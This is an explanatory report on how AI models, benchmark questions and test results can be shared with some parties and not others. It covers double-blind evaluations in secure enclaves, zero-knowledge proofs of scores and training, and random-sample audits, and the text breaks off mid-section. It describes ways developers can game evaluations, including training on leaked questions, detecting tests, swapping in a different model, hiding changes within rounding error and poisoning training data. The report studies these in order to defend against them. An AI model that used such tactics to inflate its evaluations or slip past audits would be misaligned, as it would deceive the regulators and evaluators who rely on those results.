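# Selective Disclosure in AI Governance: Sharing Models, Training Data and Test Results with Some Parties and Not Others

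## What does it mean to disclose information selectively, and why is it hard?

Selective disclosure means giving information, or the use of it, to some parties while withholding it from others. A secret ballot, for example, makes the count public but keeps each person's vote private. The same need arises in AI governance, the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. Outsiders cannot judge a powerful model without facts about it, but the people who hold those facts often have good reasons, and sometimes bad ones, to withhold them.

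A test that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 shows the conflict. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wanted to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's models, on hazardous prompts. The prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for scoring and comparing models) owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. They dealt with weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and similar hazards, and no model had processed them before. MLCommons had reason to keep them secret, because a model trained on them can score well without being any safer. Google wanted to keep the model's weights to itself. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. The score is useful to the public only if neither side could have compromised it.

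Evaluators usually settle for API access, which means sending requests to a model over a network without holding its weights. But the developer receives those requests in readable form, and could store the questions or train on them by accident. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the old choice: either the evaluator hands over the prompts or the developer hands over the weights. With frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, evaluators have mostly been the ones to concede. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Gemini test, knows of no outside evaluator who has received readable frontier weights to protect a benchmark. It also cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of the 31 models they examined.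 Those benchmarks were public, so the finding is evidence of how easily test material gets into training data, but much weaker evidence of how often developers misuse prompts they receive in confidence.

### What each party holds, and why it keeps it back

Developers hold the most information about their models. They know what data they used for training, which safety problems arose in development and how the models did on internal tests, and they run internal models more capable than any the public can use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The weights are the most valuable thing they hold. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a thief could remove its safeguards and run it without the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a company. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly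 confirmed theft of weights, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, discuss a developer's other secrets. Architecture and training methods are commercially valuable. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learns the methods saves a lot of money. Training data can be expensive to assemble and may contain personal details that European privacy law restricts a company from sharing. A description of a model's safeguards helps people who want to break them.

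Some of the motives they list are less respectable. A developer may hide its training data to protect itself from copyright claims. It may also stay vague about which version of a model an evaluator is testing, since the version that does best on a safety test may not sell best. An outsider who is refused information usually cannot tell why.

Evaluators also keep secrets, and not only to avoid spoiling their questions. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks may itself contain harmful material. A developer who knows the scoring method can also raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI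 developer would not need to build a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set.

Bucknall and colleagues express the conflict in set notation. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator requires from the owner. Similarly, let $P_E$ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner requires from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if $P_M \cap R_E$ is not empty, and a *mutual* privacy problem if $P_E \cap R_M$ is not empty either. The second overlap is less obvious, since Google has no particular need to read AVERI's prompts. But a developer does need assurance that an evaluator stays within the agreed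 bounds and protects whatever it sees, and the easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, which exposes the prompts.

Beyond these two parties the needs differ a good deal:

- Regulators need enough of the developers' knowledge to decide when to act. They also hold something that developers lack: governments have classified intelligence about the attackers who might try to steal weights.
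- Other governments have their own questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same Gemini model on a private set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context, a subject on which an American company's own tests may be thin.
- Independent researchers want training data and a view of a model's internals, because they cannot afford to train a comparable model and check the developer's claims that way.
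- Competitors would gain from nearly everything on a developer's list, and much of the secrecy exists on their account.

The public mostly wants to know whether it can rely on an AI system. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. All three groups wanted transparency chiefly to secure accuracy and privacy, but only 28% of users thought current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The respondents came from a paid online panel and the researchers' own networks, so the percentages can't be generalized to whole populations. Still, the 25-point gap between users and builders is too wide to be due to chance in a sample of this size, and it fits the fact that technical people design most of the documents developers publish.

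One simple form of selective disclosure is to give different recipients different amounts of detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests giving the public high-level summaries and sending the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. The public then has to rely on someone else's interpretation of those details.

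### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general account of the problem. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which shows the guard whether a bag is safe without revealing anything else about what is in it. Few exchanges of information are this precise, and the paper traces the difficulty to three problems.

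The *copy problem* is that once information is shared, the giver can no longer control its use. Released weights are the clearest case in AI. A hosting site can take the files down, but anyone who has already downloaded them keeps them. Sharing test questions creates the same problem on a smaller scale. API access partly solves the problem for the developer, who keeps the only copy of the model and can cut off a user who misbehaves. But an evaluator who tests the model through an API has to send its test questions to the developer, and then can't control how the developer uses them.

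The *bundling problem* is that one fact often cannot be shared, or believed, without revealing others. The paper's example is a driving licence. A doorman needs to know only that a customer is old enough to come in, but the card also shows a name, an address and a height. The customer cannot show only the date of birth, because the doorman believes it only when he sees it next to a matching photograph on an official card. When an evaluator asks exactly which version of a model it is testing, a precise answer may also reveal details of the architecture or of later training. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would identify the version without revealing those details.

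Both problems shrink if a trusted third party examines everything and reports only what matters. But an overseer who sees everything must also be overseen, which is known as the *recursive oversight problem*. If Google and MLCommons had both given their secrets to one auditor, that auditor would have held both Gemini's weights and the unspoiled questions, and someone would have had to check its security and honesty.

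*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) later added an *edit problem*. The holder of information can change it before passing it on, and the recipient has no way to tell. For AI, this may matter as much as copying, because a developer could show the auditor one model and sell another.

Trask and colleagues divide a well-controlled flow of information into five components, and the Gemini test needed some version of each.

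*Input privacy* means that a party can process information without seeing it. The Gemini test required this in both directions, because the model had to answer prompts that Google could not read, and AVERI had to get answers from weights that it could not read. The basic tool is encryption, which turns information into a coded form that only the holder of the right key can decode. Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way to the recipient, but input privacy also requires the information to stay hidden while a computer is working on it.

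*Output privacy* means that the recipient of a result cannot infer the hidden information from it. A model's answers contain information about the model itself. If a developer reveals the probabilities that its model assigns to each possible next word, for instance, an attacker can use them to calculate the width of the model's internal layers. The main technical tool is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change a published result. *Structured Transparency*, an Open University teaching page on the framework, explains that not every flow needs every component, since someone who supplies the input and also receives the output already knows the input. AVERI was in that position with its prompts, so between the two parties, output privacy was needed mainly to protect Google, though a published transcript would have exposed the prompts to everyone.

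*Input verification* lets a party check where information came from and whether it is the right information. AVERI needed to know that the model under test was the real Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and not an especially cautious variant. The main tools for this are hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes and does not reveal its content. If Google published the hash of the weights that its customers use, and the test machine computed the same hash, AVERI would know that the two files matched without seeing either (though it would still have to trust that the published hash belonged to the model on sale). A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check with the matching public key, so it shows where a file came from. Hashes can also be used to check evaluators. *Benchmarking is Broken*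 (2025) proposes that the people who write a test publish hashes of the questions and answers beforehand, so that nobody can swap an item unnoticed to help or hurt a particular model.

*Output verification* means checking that the machine ran the agreed prompts through the agreed model and reported the actual results. Without it, a developer could alter the evaluation code and return a flattering score even if every input was genuine.

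*Flow governance* covers who may change the arrangement. In the Gemini test, code could run only after both parties approved it, and whichever party started the machine gained one extra power, to switch it off. Legal devices such as escrow, and physical ones such as a deposit box that needs two keys, do the same job.

These components conflict, because the more a party hides, the less the others can check. This is the bundling problem again. Trask and colleagues see promise in newer cryptography largely because it could reduce this conflict. For example, a doorman could confirm from a signed statement that someone is over eighteen without seeing their date of birth. However, they think technology can only ease the copy problem, never fully solve it.

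### Who ought to know?

The framework takes the desired flow of information as given and deals only with how to enforce it. Its inventors acknowledge that an ideal flow raises the question "ideal for whom?", and that the people with the power to design a system may want something quite different from the people who live with it. A company could meet the technical standard in full and still manipulate its users. In the inventors' example, the company studies users' online behaviour under perfect encryption, with every individual record protected, and then uses the results for this purpose.

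According to *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), even the most detailed regulatory frameworks do not specify what must be visible, to whom and under what conditions. The paper proposes that disclosure should depend on a person's role, so that auditors, recruiters and job candidates each get the information they need to meet an obligation or exercise a right.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) offers an older and broader answer. Contextual integrity requires information to flow in ways that suit the context it came from and follow that context's norms of distribution. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but telling the patient's employer would send the same information to the wrong recipient on the wrong terms, even though the patient had already shared it with the doctor. On this view, privacy has little to do with how many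 people know something. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared.

Those questions also apply well to AI. If an evaluator finds that a model can help to make a weapon, it might be proper to tell the developer and a regulator in confidence but improper to publish the finding online. The theory is less useful for settling new disputes, because it relies on norms that a context already has. Medicine has had centuries to form its norms, but outside testing of frontier models is only a few years old, and the parties still disagree about what is customary. Nissenbaum was also writing about personal information. A company's trade secrets may deserve protection too, but for different reasons, so a norm that protects patients does not automatically apply to companies.

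### Four kinds of method, and what each asks people to trust

The available methods fall into four kinds. None of them removes the need for trust, and they differ mainly in where they put it.

*Mathematical proof* relies on cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, and other techniques let several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own data hidden. The parties have to trust the mathematics, which is usually the safest part, and the software that implements it, which is less safe. They also have to agree that the proven statement is the one that matters. Computing directly on encrypted data takes heavy processing even for simple tasks, and splitting the computation between parties requires heavy traffic between them. In early 2025, Bucknall and colleagues also found that the existing proposals for zero-knowledge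 audits let the developer see the whole audit, so they protected only one side.

*Protected hardware* mainly means the secure enclave, a part of a processor that encrypts its own memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The parties using an enclave trust the chip maker to have kept the chip's built-in keys secret, and they trust the chip maker and the cloud company not to collude. In the Gemini test, which used an enclave, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services also signed and checked the evidence of what the machine was running. *Double Blind Evals* concedes that this increased the trust AVERI had to place in Google.

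*Trusted intermediaries* need no new technology. A neutral body sees both sides' secrets and tells each side, or the public, only what they should learn. Everyone has to trust that body to be competent, secure and unbiased, and developers have to give up some control, which they may resist. A lighter version uses software as the intermediary. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a workflow in which a researcher proposes a question about a company's system, the company approves it, and the researcher learns only the answer. This protects the company's information well, but the researcher has to reveal the question to the company.

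*Legal duties and contracts* are the most common method and the cheapest to set up. A developer promises not to log an evaluator's prompts, or an evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement. Each side trusts that the other will keep its word, and that a breach would be discovered and a court would act on it. The main weakness is that a breach may go undetected. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether outside evaluators get it, or whether anyone could verify that a developer was honouring it. An honest developer can also leak test questions by accident, and a contract cannot make them secret again.

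In practice, people combine the four. The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) warns that the technical tools are not "silver bullets" and that, even when they are combined, it is hard to balance usefulness, efficiency and ease of use. The Gemini test needed legal agreements as well as an enclave, and those who ran it report that the main bottleneck was the agreements and the code review, not computing power.

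Unlike the other three, law can also compel an unwilling party to take part. A proof or an enclave protects information that its holder has already agreed to put to use. When Bucknall and colleagues wrote, evaluations of frontier models rested on voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked an evaluator's terms could refuse the evaluation, and evaluators had little power to demand deeper access or privacy of their own. A legal duty would give evaluators more power, though Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted one could give them too much and make the models less secure.

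## Can a developer prove a claim about a model without revealing the model?

A developer can prove a claim about a model without revealing the model if a computer can check the claim step by step, as with "these weights answered 820 of these 1,000 questions correctly". The developer publishes a value that commits it to one set of weights, then proves statements about those weights without showing them. The difficulty is mostly the amount of computation the proofs need, which has fallen a lot since 2024 but is still too high for much of what auditors want to know about frontier models.

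### Commitments

A commitment is a published value that prevents the owner of a secret from changing it later. The simplest kind is a hash. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic used hashes this way when it described Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers, but without the details readers had to trust the company. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, therefore published hashes of documents describing some of the flaws and the attacks that exploit them. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

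The hashes don't help attackers, and nobody can feasibly write a second document with the same hash, so Anthropic could not find a flaw in June and pretend to have known about it in April. But until Anthropic releases the document, the hash proves very little, because the hashed files "could be empty", as Carlini and colleagues point out.

Anthropic (2026) has since made the practice routine. On 2 November its public dashboard listed 7,349 hashes, one for each finding. An entry shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer. Anthropic then adds the flaw's severity, and it adds the project's name when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list. If a company could quietly delete entries, it could publish many guesses and reveal only the ones that turned out well. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records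 and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared.

A plain hash hides a long document well but not a short answer. If a developer published the hash of "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and compare. Cryptographers therefore mix the message $m$ with a long random number $r$ and publish $c = \mathrm{Com}(m; r)$. To open the commitment, the owner reveals $m$ and $r$. A developer can commit to a model in the same way, using the weights as the message.

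Opening such a commitment would reveal the weights, however. A developer who wants to keep them secret for good needs a zero-knowledge proof.

### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover, who knows a secret, and a verifier, who wants to know whether a public statement about it is true. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, list the properties that such proofs need when people use them to check AI models:

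- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts it.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has almost no chance of getting the verifier to accept it.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the secret.

A common classroom example uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a verifier who is colour-blind. The verifier holds one ball in each hand, hides them behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. The prover then says whether they were swapped. A prover who can see the colours is right every time. One who is guessing has a 50% chance of being right each time, so the chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. The verifier becomes convinced that the balls differ in colour without learning which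 one is red.

### Why checking can be cheaper than computing

Most of the work in running a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a prover claims that $AB = C$, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. The verifier could find the error by redoing the multiplication, but in the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that needs less computation. The verifier sets each entry of a vector $r$ to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, then compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$.

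If $r = (0,1)$, then $Br = (6,8)$ and $A(Br) = (22,50)$, but $Cr = (22,51)$, so the verifier catches the error. The verifier also catches it with $(1,1)$. With $(1,0)$, both sides equal $(19,43)$ and the verifier misses the error, as it does with $(0,0)$. The test therefore fails for two of the four possible vectors, or half the time.

Each round catches a false claim with probability at least 1/2, whatever the matrices. If an entry of $C$ is wrong, changing only the coin toss for its column changes the gap between the two sides in that entry's row, so the gap cannot be zero for both outcomes of the toss. A false claim therefore passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most $1/2^{20}$, or one in 1,048,576.

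The test saves no work on 2-by-2 matrices, but it does on large ones. For matrices with $n$ rows and columns, the ordinary method takes about $n^3$ multiplications, and one round of the test takes about $3n^2$. When $n$ is 10,000, the ordinary method takes about a trillion multiplications, and all 20 rounds of the test take about six billion.

Freivalds' test alone would not keep the weights secret, because the verifier needs $A$, $B$ and $C$, and in a language model one of these would be the weights. Zero-knowledge systems apply a similar idea to numbers the prover has committed to. They turn the model's calculation into equations between polynomials and check the equations at a random point. Two different polynomials almost never agree at a point drawn from a large enough range, so one check is as reliable as many rounds of Freivalds' test. The prover also disguises the numbers it sends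 so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

Some operations in a neural network do not reduce to addition and multiplication. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution: the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct values. The paper also explains how the prover can work without a live verifier by deriving the random choices from a hash of its own earlier messages. This prevents the prover from picking convenient values and lets anyone check the finished proof later.

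### Proving a test score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first full demonstration of a proved test score for many types of model. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no conversation between the two sides. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer translates the model into a circuit, which is a fixed list of simple operations. This produces a large key for making proofs and a small one that anyone can use to check them.
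2. The developer runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way and records the answers.
3. For each question, the developer proves that a model whose weights have a particular hash gives the recorded answer. The question, the answer and the hash are public, but the weights stay secret.
4. The developer packages the proofs. A reader checks that they are valid, that they all carry the same hash, and that the score adds up.

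In the last step, the developer chooses how much to reveal. The simplest package shows every answer, and a rival could use the answers to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead add one more proof, which shows that all the individual proofs are valid and that the score is correct, and reveal only the score. This protects the developer better, but outsiders can no longer use the individual answers to find problems that the test was never meant to measure. For example, a face recognition system with good overall accuracy may do much worse on women or on people with darker skin, which a proved average would hide.

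A developer can train a model on the test questions and then give a valid proof of its high score. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the auditor first set the scoring method and the pass mark. The developer then commits to the weights, and only afterwards does the auditor choose the questions, so the developer can't adapt the model to them. But the developer still sees the questions during the audit, so the auditor cannot safely reuse them for the developer's next model.

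### Proving what went into a model

A test score does not show how the developer made the model. A photographer may want to know whether a company trained a model on their pictures, but the company may refuse to show anyone its training data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a two-stage system for such disputes.

The first stage covers training. The developer publishes a commitment to every training example, and a public source of random numbers fixes the order in which the examples will be used. In each small step of training, the computer runs the model on a few examples, works out which changes to the weights would reduce the error, and makes them. The developer proves that each step followed the rules, then commits to the finished weights. The chain of proofs starts from random weights or a public model,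 so there is no point at which the developer could add undeclared data.

In the second stage, someone asks a question in the form of a function $F(\text{data}, \text{weights})$. The developer computes the result and publishes it with a proof that the calculation used the committed data and weights. For the photographer, $F$ would compare every training image with their picture and report whether any was too similar. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of such an audit at $108 for a set of 1,020 flower photographs. It cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision required, to check whether a film recommendation system ranks an item suspiciously low.

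Proving the training stage takes far more computation. The researchers used MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. At that rate, proving a single pass over the flower photographs would take between 13 hours and four days on one machine. The researchers trained their models in full but only estimated the cost of proving all of the training.

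ZkAudit also has limits that faster computers would not remove. It reveals the model's architecture. It shows that the developer trained on the committed data, but it does not rule out that somebody planted harmful examples among them. Before committing to the data, a developer could also alter a copyrighted picture just enough to pass the similarity check. The developer also has to agree to the audit question, and no company would agree to run a function that printed its training data, even though it would be easy to compute.

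For some kinds of model, a developer can prove that training followed the stated rule without repeating the training. Melissaris and colleagues did this for XGBoost, a popular method that builds many small decision trees to classify records such as loan applications. Their proof starts from the finished trees and checks that every branch is the one the training rule would have chosen. There is no obvious equivalent for neural networks, because the finished weights do not show which steps produced them.

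The same researchers found security flaws in earlier proofs of training and of model use. The arithmetic in these proofs wraps around like a clock when a number gets too large. A cheating developer could exploit this to pass off a model that had never gone through the stated training. An auditor who relies on a proof therefore also needs someone to inspect the software that checks it.

### What proofs cost, and how far they are from frontier models

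South and colleagues' largest language model had only 250,000 parameters. Proving that it had produced one token (a word or part of a word) took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key. Specialised systems soon did much better. zkLLM, developed by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang and also from 2024, could handle a model with 13 billion parameters. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, say it takes up to 15 minutes per token. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a shorter time, shown in the table below, for zkLLM on the smaller Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

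| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | One token of output | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB | 2.7 s |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One training step on one image | 3.5 million | 47.5–328 s | 9 kB | 0.01 s |
| zkLLM | One run of the model | 7 billion | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Liang and colleagues | A score on a 512-token text | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 17–20 MB | under 0.5 s |

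Liang and colleagues report a proof time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. This is a good estimate rather than a measured time for a complete proof, because they added up the times for separate operations, some of them interpolated. The figure also leaves out the commitment to the weights, which would take about half an hour but only has to be made once per model.

The newest systems are faster or handle larger models, but each involves a trade-off. *Sable* (November 2026) took 92 seconds to produce a proof for a 64-layer language model, after a first run of about 25 minutes that was mostly spent preparing the software. Its zero-knowledge mode does not exist yet, so it can prove that a calculation is correct but cannot guarantee that the weights stay secret. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that people in the field often use "ZK" for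 proofs that are merely short, so a buyer cannot tell from the label alone whether a system keeps anything secret. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handled a model with 70 billion parameters, but it proved only a sample of the layers, and the result comes from a single run.

Some audits are practical at these speeds. At 131 seconds each, 1,000 short test questions would take about 36 hours on one graphics processor, which is a modest amount of computation for an annual audit of a 13-billion-parameter model. Frontier models are much larger, though developers rarely publish their size, and the tests that matter most for safety are also much longer. In these tests, a model may work on a task for hours, writing and running programs. South and colleagues point out that a private proof for a coding test would have to cover running the code as well as the model's own calculations. Proving a whole training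 run is harder still, since the computation required grows with every training step, and none of these systems comes close to doing it for a frontier model.

Another problem is that many systems, including that of Liang and colleagues, convert the weights to whole numbers before making the proof. Strictly speaking, the proof then covers a rounded copy of the model rather than the model customers use. *Sable* is designed to avoid this by proving the exact calculation.

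### Checking a random sample

An approach that needs less computation is to commit to a record of all the work and then check a few randomly chosen parts. Jin and colleagues built such a system, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) but are not allowed to see the weights.

AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. As training runs, the company saves each block's inputs and outputs and sends the customer their hashes. Afterwards the customer picks some blocks at random, so the company has to send the hashes before it knows which blocks will be checked. For each chosen block, a secure enclave on the company's side loads the saved inputs, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the saved outputs. Each block's output is the next block's input, so a company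 that falsifies a result has to leave at least one block whose saved outputs don't match the repeated calculation.

If a fraction $p$ of the steps is false and the customer checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, the chance of missing every false step is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the customer catches the company about 95% of the time. This rate depends on the fraction of steps that are false and hardly at all on the length of the training run, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million steps as for ten thousand. If only one step in a million is false, the same 300 checks find it about 0.03% of the time.

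Sampling is therefore good at catching a company that skips much of the work, but much worse at catching one that makes a small, deliberate change. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would expose a company that skipped a quarter of the training steps 87% of the time. But if the company alters a tenth of the parameters at a single step, it goes undetected half the time even when the customer checks half the blocks. Sampling works better when the customer knows which blocks are likely to be affected. When a tenth of the training data is poisoned, checking a random 20% of all blocks detects the poisoning 36% of the time, while checking 10% of the blocks where data enters the model detects it 98% of the time.

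AFTUNE adds relatively little computing time. It lengthened training of a 14-billion-parameter model by 11–28%, and checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. By comparison, Jin and colleagues put the overhead of the leading zero-knowledge systems at thousands of times the original computation. However, AFTUNE keeps the weights secret only as long as the enclave is secure, and the customer relies on attestation, the hardware's signed statement of what software it is running, to know that the check was genuine. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents a method that needs no enclave and adds only milliseconds of computation, but its proofs contain some of the model's weights, and repeated checks could reveal more.

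The random checks also have to allow for small differences, because two machines can round the same calculation differently. Jin and colleagues tested their own system and found that, with a common 16-bit number format, a dishonest company could hide changes to a model's answers within this allowance. With 32-bit numbers, the allowance was far too small to exploit.

Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs make the most sense for occasional audits on request. For a service that answers users continuously, proving a random sample of answers takes far less computation but gives a weaker, statistical guarantee.

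### What a proof cannot settle

A proved score applies only to the committed weights, and the company may be selling a different model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists lying about which model is in use among the threats a regulator should expect from companies that run AI systems. South and colleagues propose letting a customer who has received an answer challenge the company to prove that the answer came from weights with the same hash as the tested model. Each challenge covers only one answer, so customers would have to issue them at random and often enough to make substituting another model risky. Somebody also has to pay for the proofs, and a company that charged too much for them would face few challenges.

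A model with the right weights can still behave differently in use than it did in testing. Ansari argues that much of what an AI system can do now depends on what happens after training, such as how long the model may work on a problem and which tools it can use. A company could prove that a model failed a hacking test with no tools, then sell it inside a product that gives it a web browser and a place to run code. The proof would still be valid, but it would be weak evidence of what the product can do.

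A proof also cannot make a poor test informative. South and colleagues accept that a proved result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". One of the safety checks that Liang and colleagues suggest measures the probability a model assigns to a set of written refusals. A model could do well on that check and still help someone who words a dangerous request in a way the auditor did not think of. A developer who chooses the test can also try several in private and publish a proof of only the best result. Readers could not know about the others unless the developer had committed beforehand to publishing every result.

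## Can an evaluator test a secret model with secret questions?

An evaluator can test a secret model with secret questions if both go into a secure enclave, where even the machine's operator cannot read them. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute both tested a Google model this way in 2026. So far the method suits short questions put to a model that fits on one machine. It also requires the evaluator to trust the companies that make the chips and run the cloud.

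With a zero-knowledge proof or an API, the developer usually sees the questions, and testing on the evaluator's own machines requires the weights. (Open-weight models raise no such conflict, since the evaluator can simply download them.)

### How leaked questions inflate scores

When test questions get into a model's training data, the model can learn the answers to them, and its score then overstates how well it handles new questions. Researchers call this benchmark contamination. Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that it was widespread, but the models they studied are now old. Trask and colleagues, who ran the Gemini test, cite a 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that contamination raises scores, and raises them more when more test material has leaked or the model is larger. Frontier models are among the largest, so a leak that barely changes a small model's score could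 change theirs a good deal.

A developer that has promised not to log an evaluator's prompts may still log them by accident. An enclave prevents this because the developer never receives the prompts in readable form.

Secret questions do not stop every way of gaming a test. Trask and colleagues mention a leading lab that tried 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the one that scored highest.

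### How an enclave works

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company they don't fully trust. A dishonest cloud company could read the customer's data. It could also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. An enclave guards against both, in five steps:

1. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
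2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone who opened up the machine and inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.
3. As the machine starts up, each layer of software takes a hash of the next layer before handing over control to it. These hashes, known as measurements, cover everything from the start-up code through the operating system to the application.
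4. The chip signs a report that lists the measurements. This report is the attestation. It also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated, and only this enclave can decrypt what people encrypt with that key.
5. The user checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected ones. The report must also include a random number that the user has just supplied, which prevents the operator from passing off an old report as a new one. The user sends data only if every check succeeds.

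Finally, the user has to know which measurements to expect. A hash shows that the machine is running some fixed piece of software, but not which one. Developers can solve this with a reproducible build. They publish the source code and set up the build so that anyone who repeats it gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same hash. Users who don't have time to do this can rely on someone else's rebuild. One honest person who gets a different hash and publishes it is enough to expose a substitution.

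The lowest layers, inside the processor, are closed, so nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because the user already trusts the chip maker to sign the attestation, and because these layers are identical for every customer, so an operator cannot use them to target one victim. The second reason holds for targeted attacks, but a flaw in a shared layer affects every customer at once. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation alone cannot guarantee that a system has no vulnerabilities or backdoors.

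Attestation also offers no protection if the approved software is unsafe. For example, if the software includes a remote login program, an administrator could wait for the user to accept the report, then log in and change the code. Operating systems for enclaves therefore leave out support for remote login, keyboards and screens, and restrict what applications can send out.

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors, which had no such protection until Nvidia's H100. With the H100, the main processor and the graphics processor each prove what they are running, and they encrypt the data that passes between them.

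### What two distrustful parties need as well

An enclave protects a customer from a cloud company, but a "double-blind test", as its organisers call it, must also protect two customers sharing a machine from each other.

Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that takes in two numbers, outputs the name of the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation and then send in their balances. This works because both can read the whole program beforehand.

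In an AI test, some of the code may be secret too. The software that runs a model can reveal how the developer designed the model, and the scoring code can reveal what the evaluator is looking for. If neither side can read the other's code, neither can be sure that code won't copy its own secrets out of the enclave.

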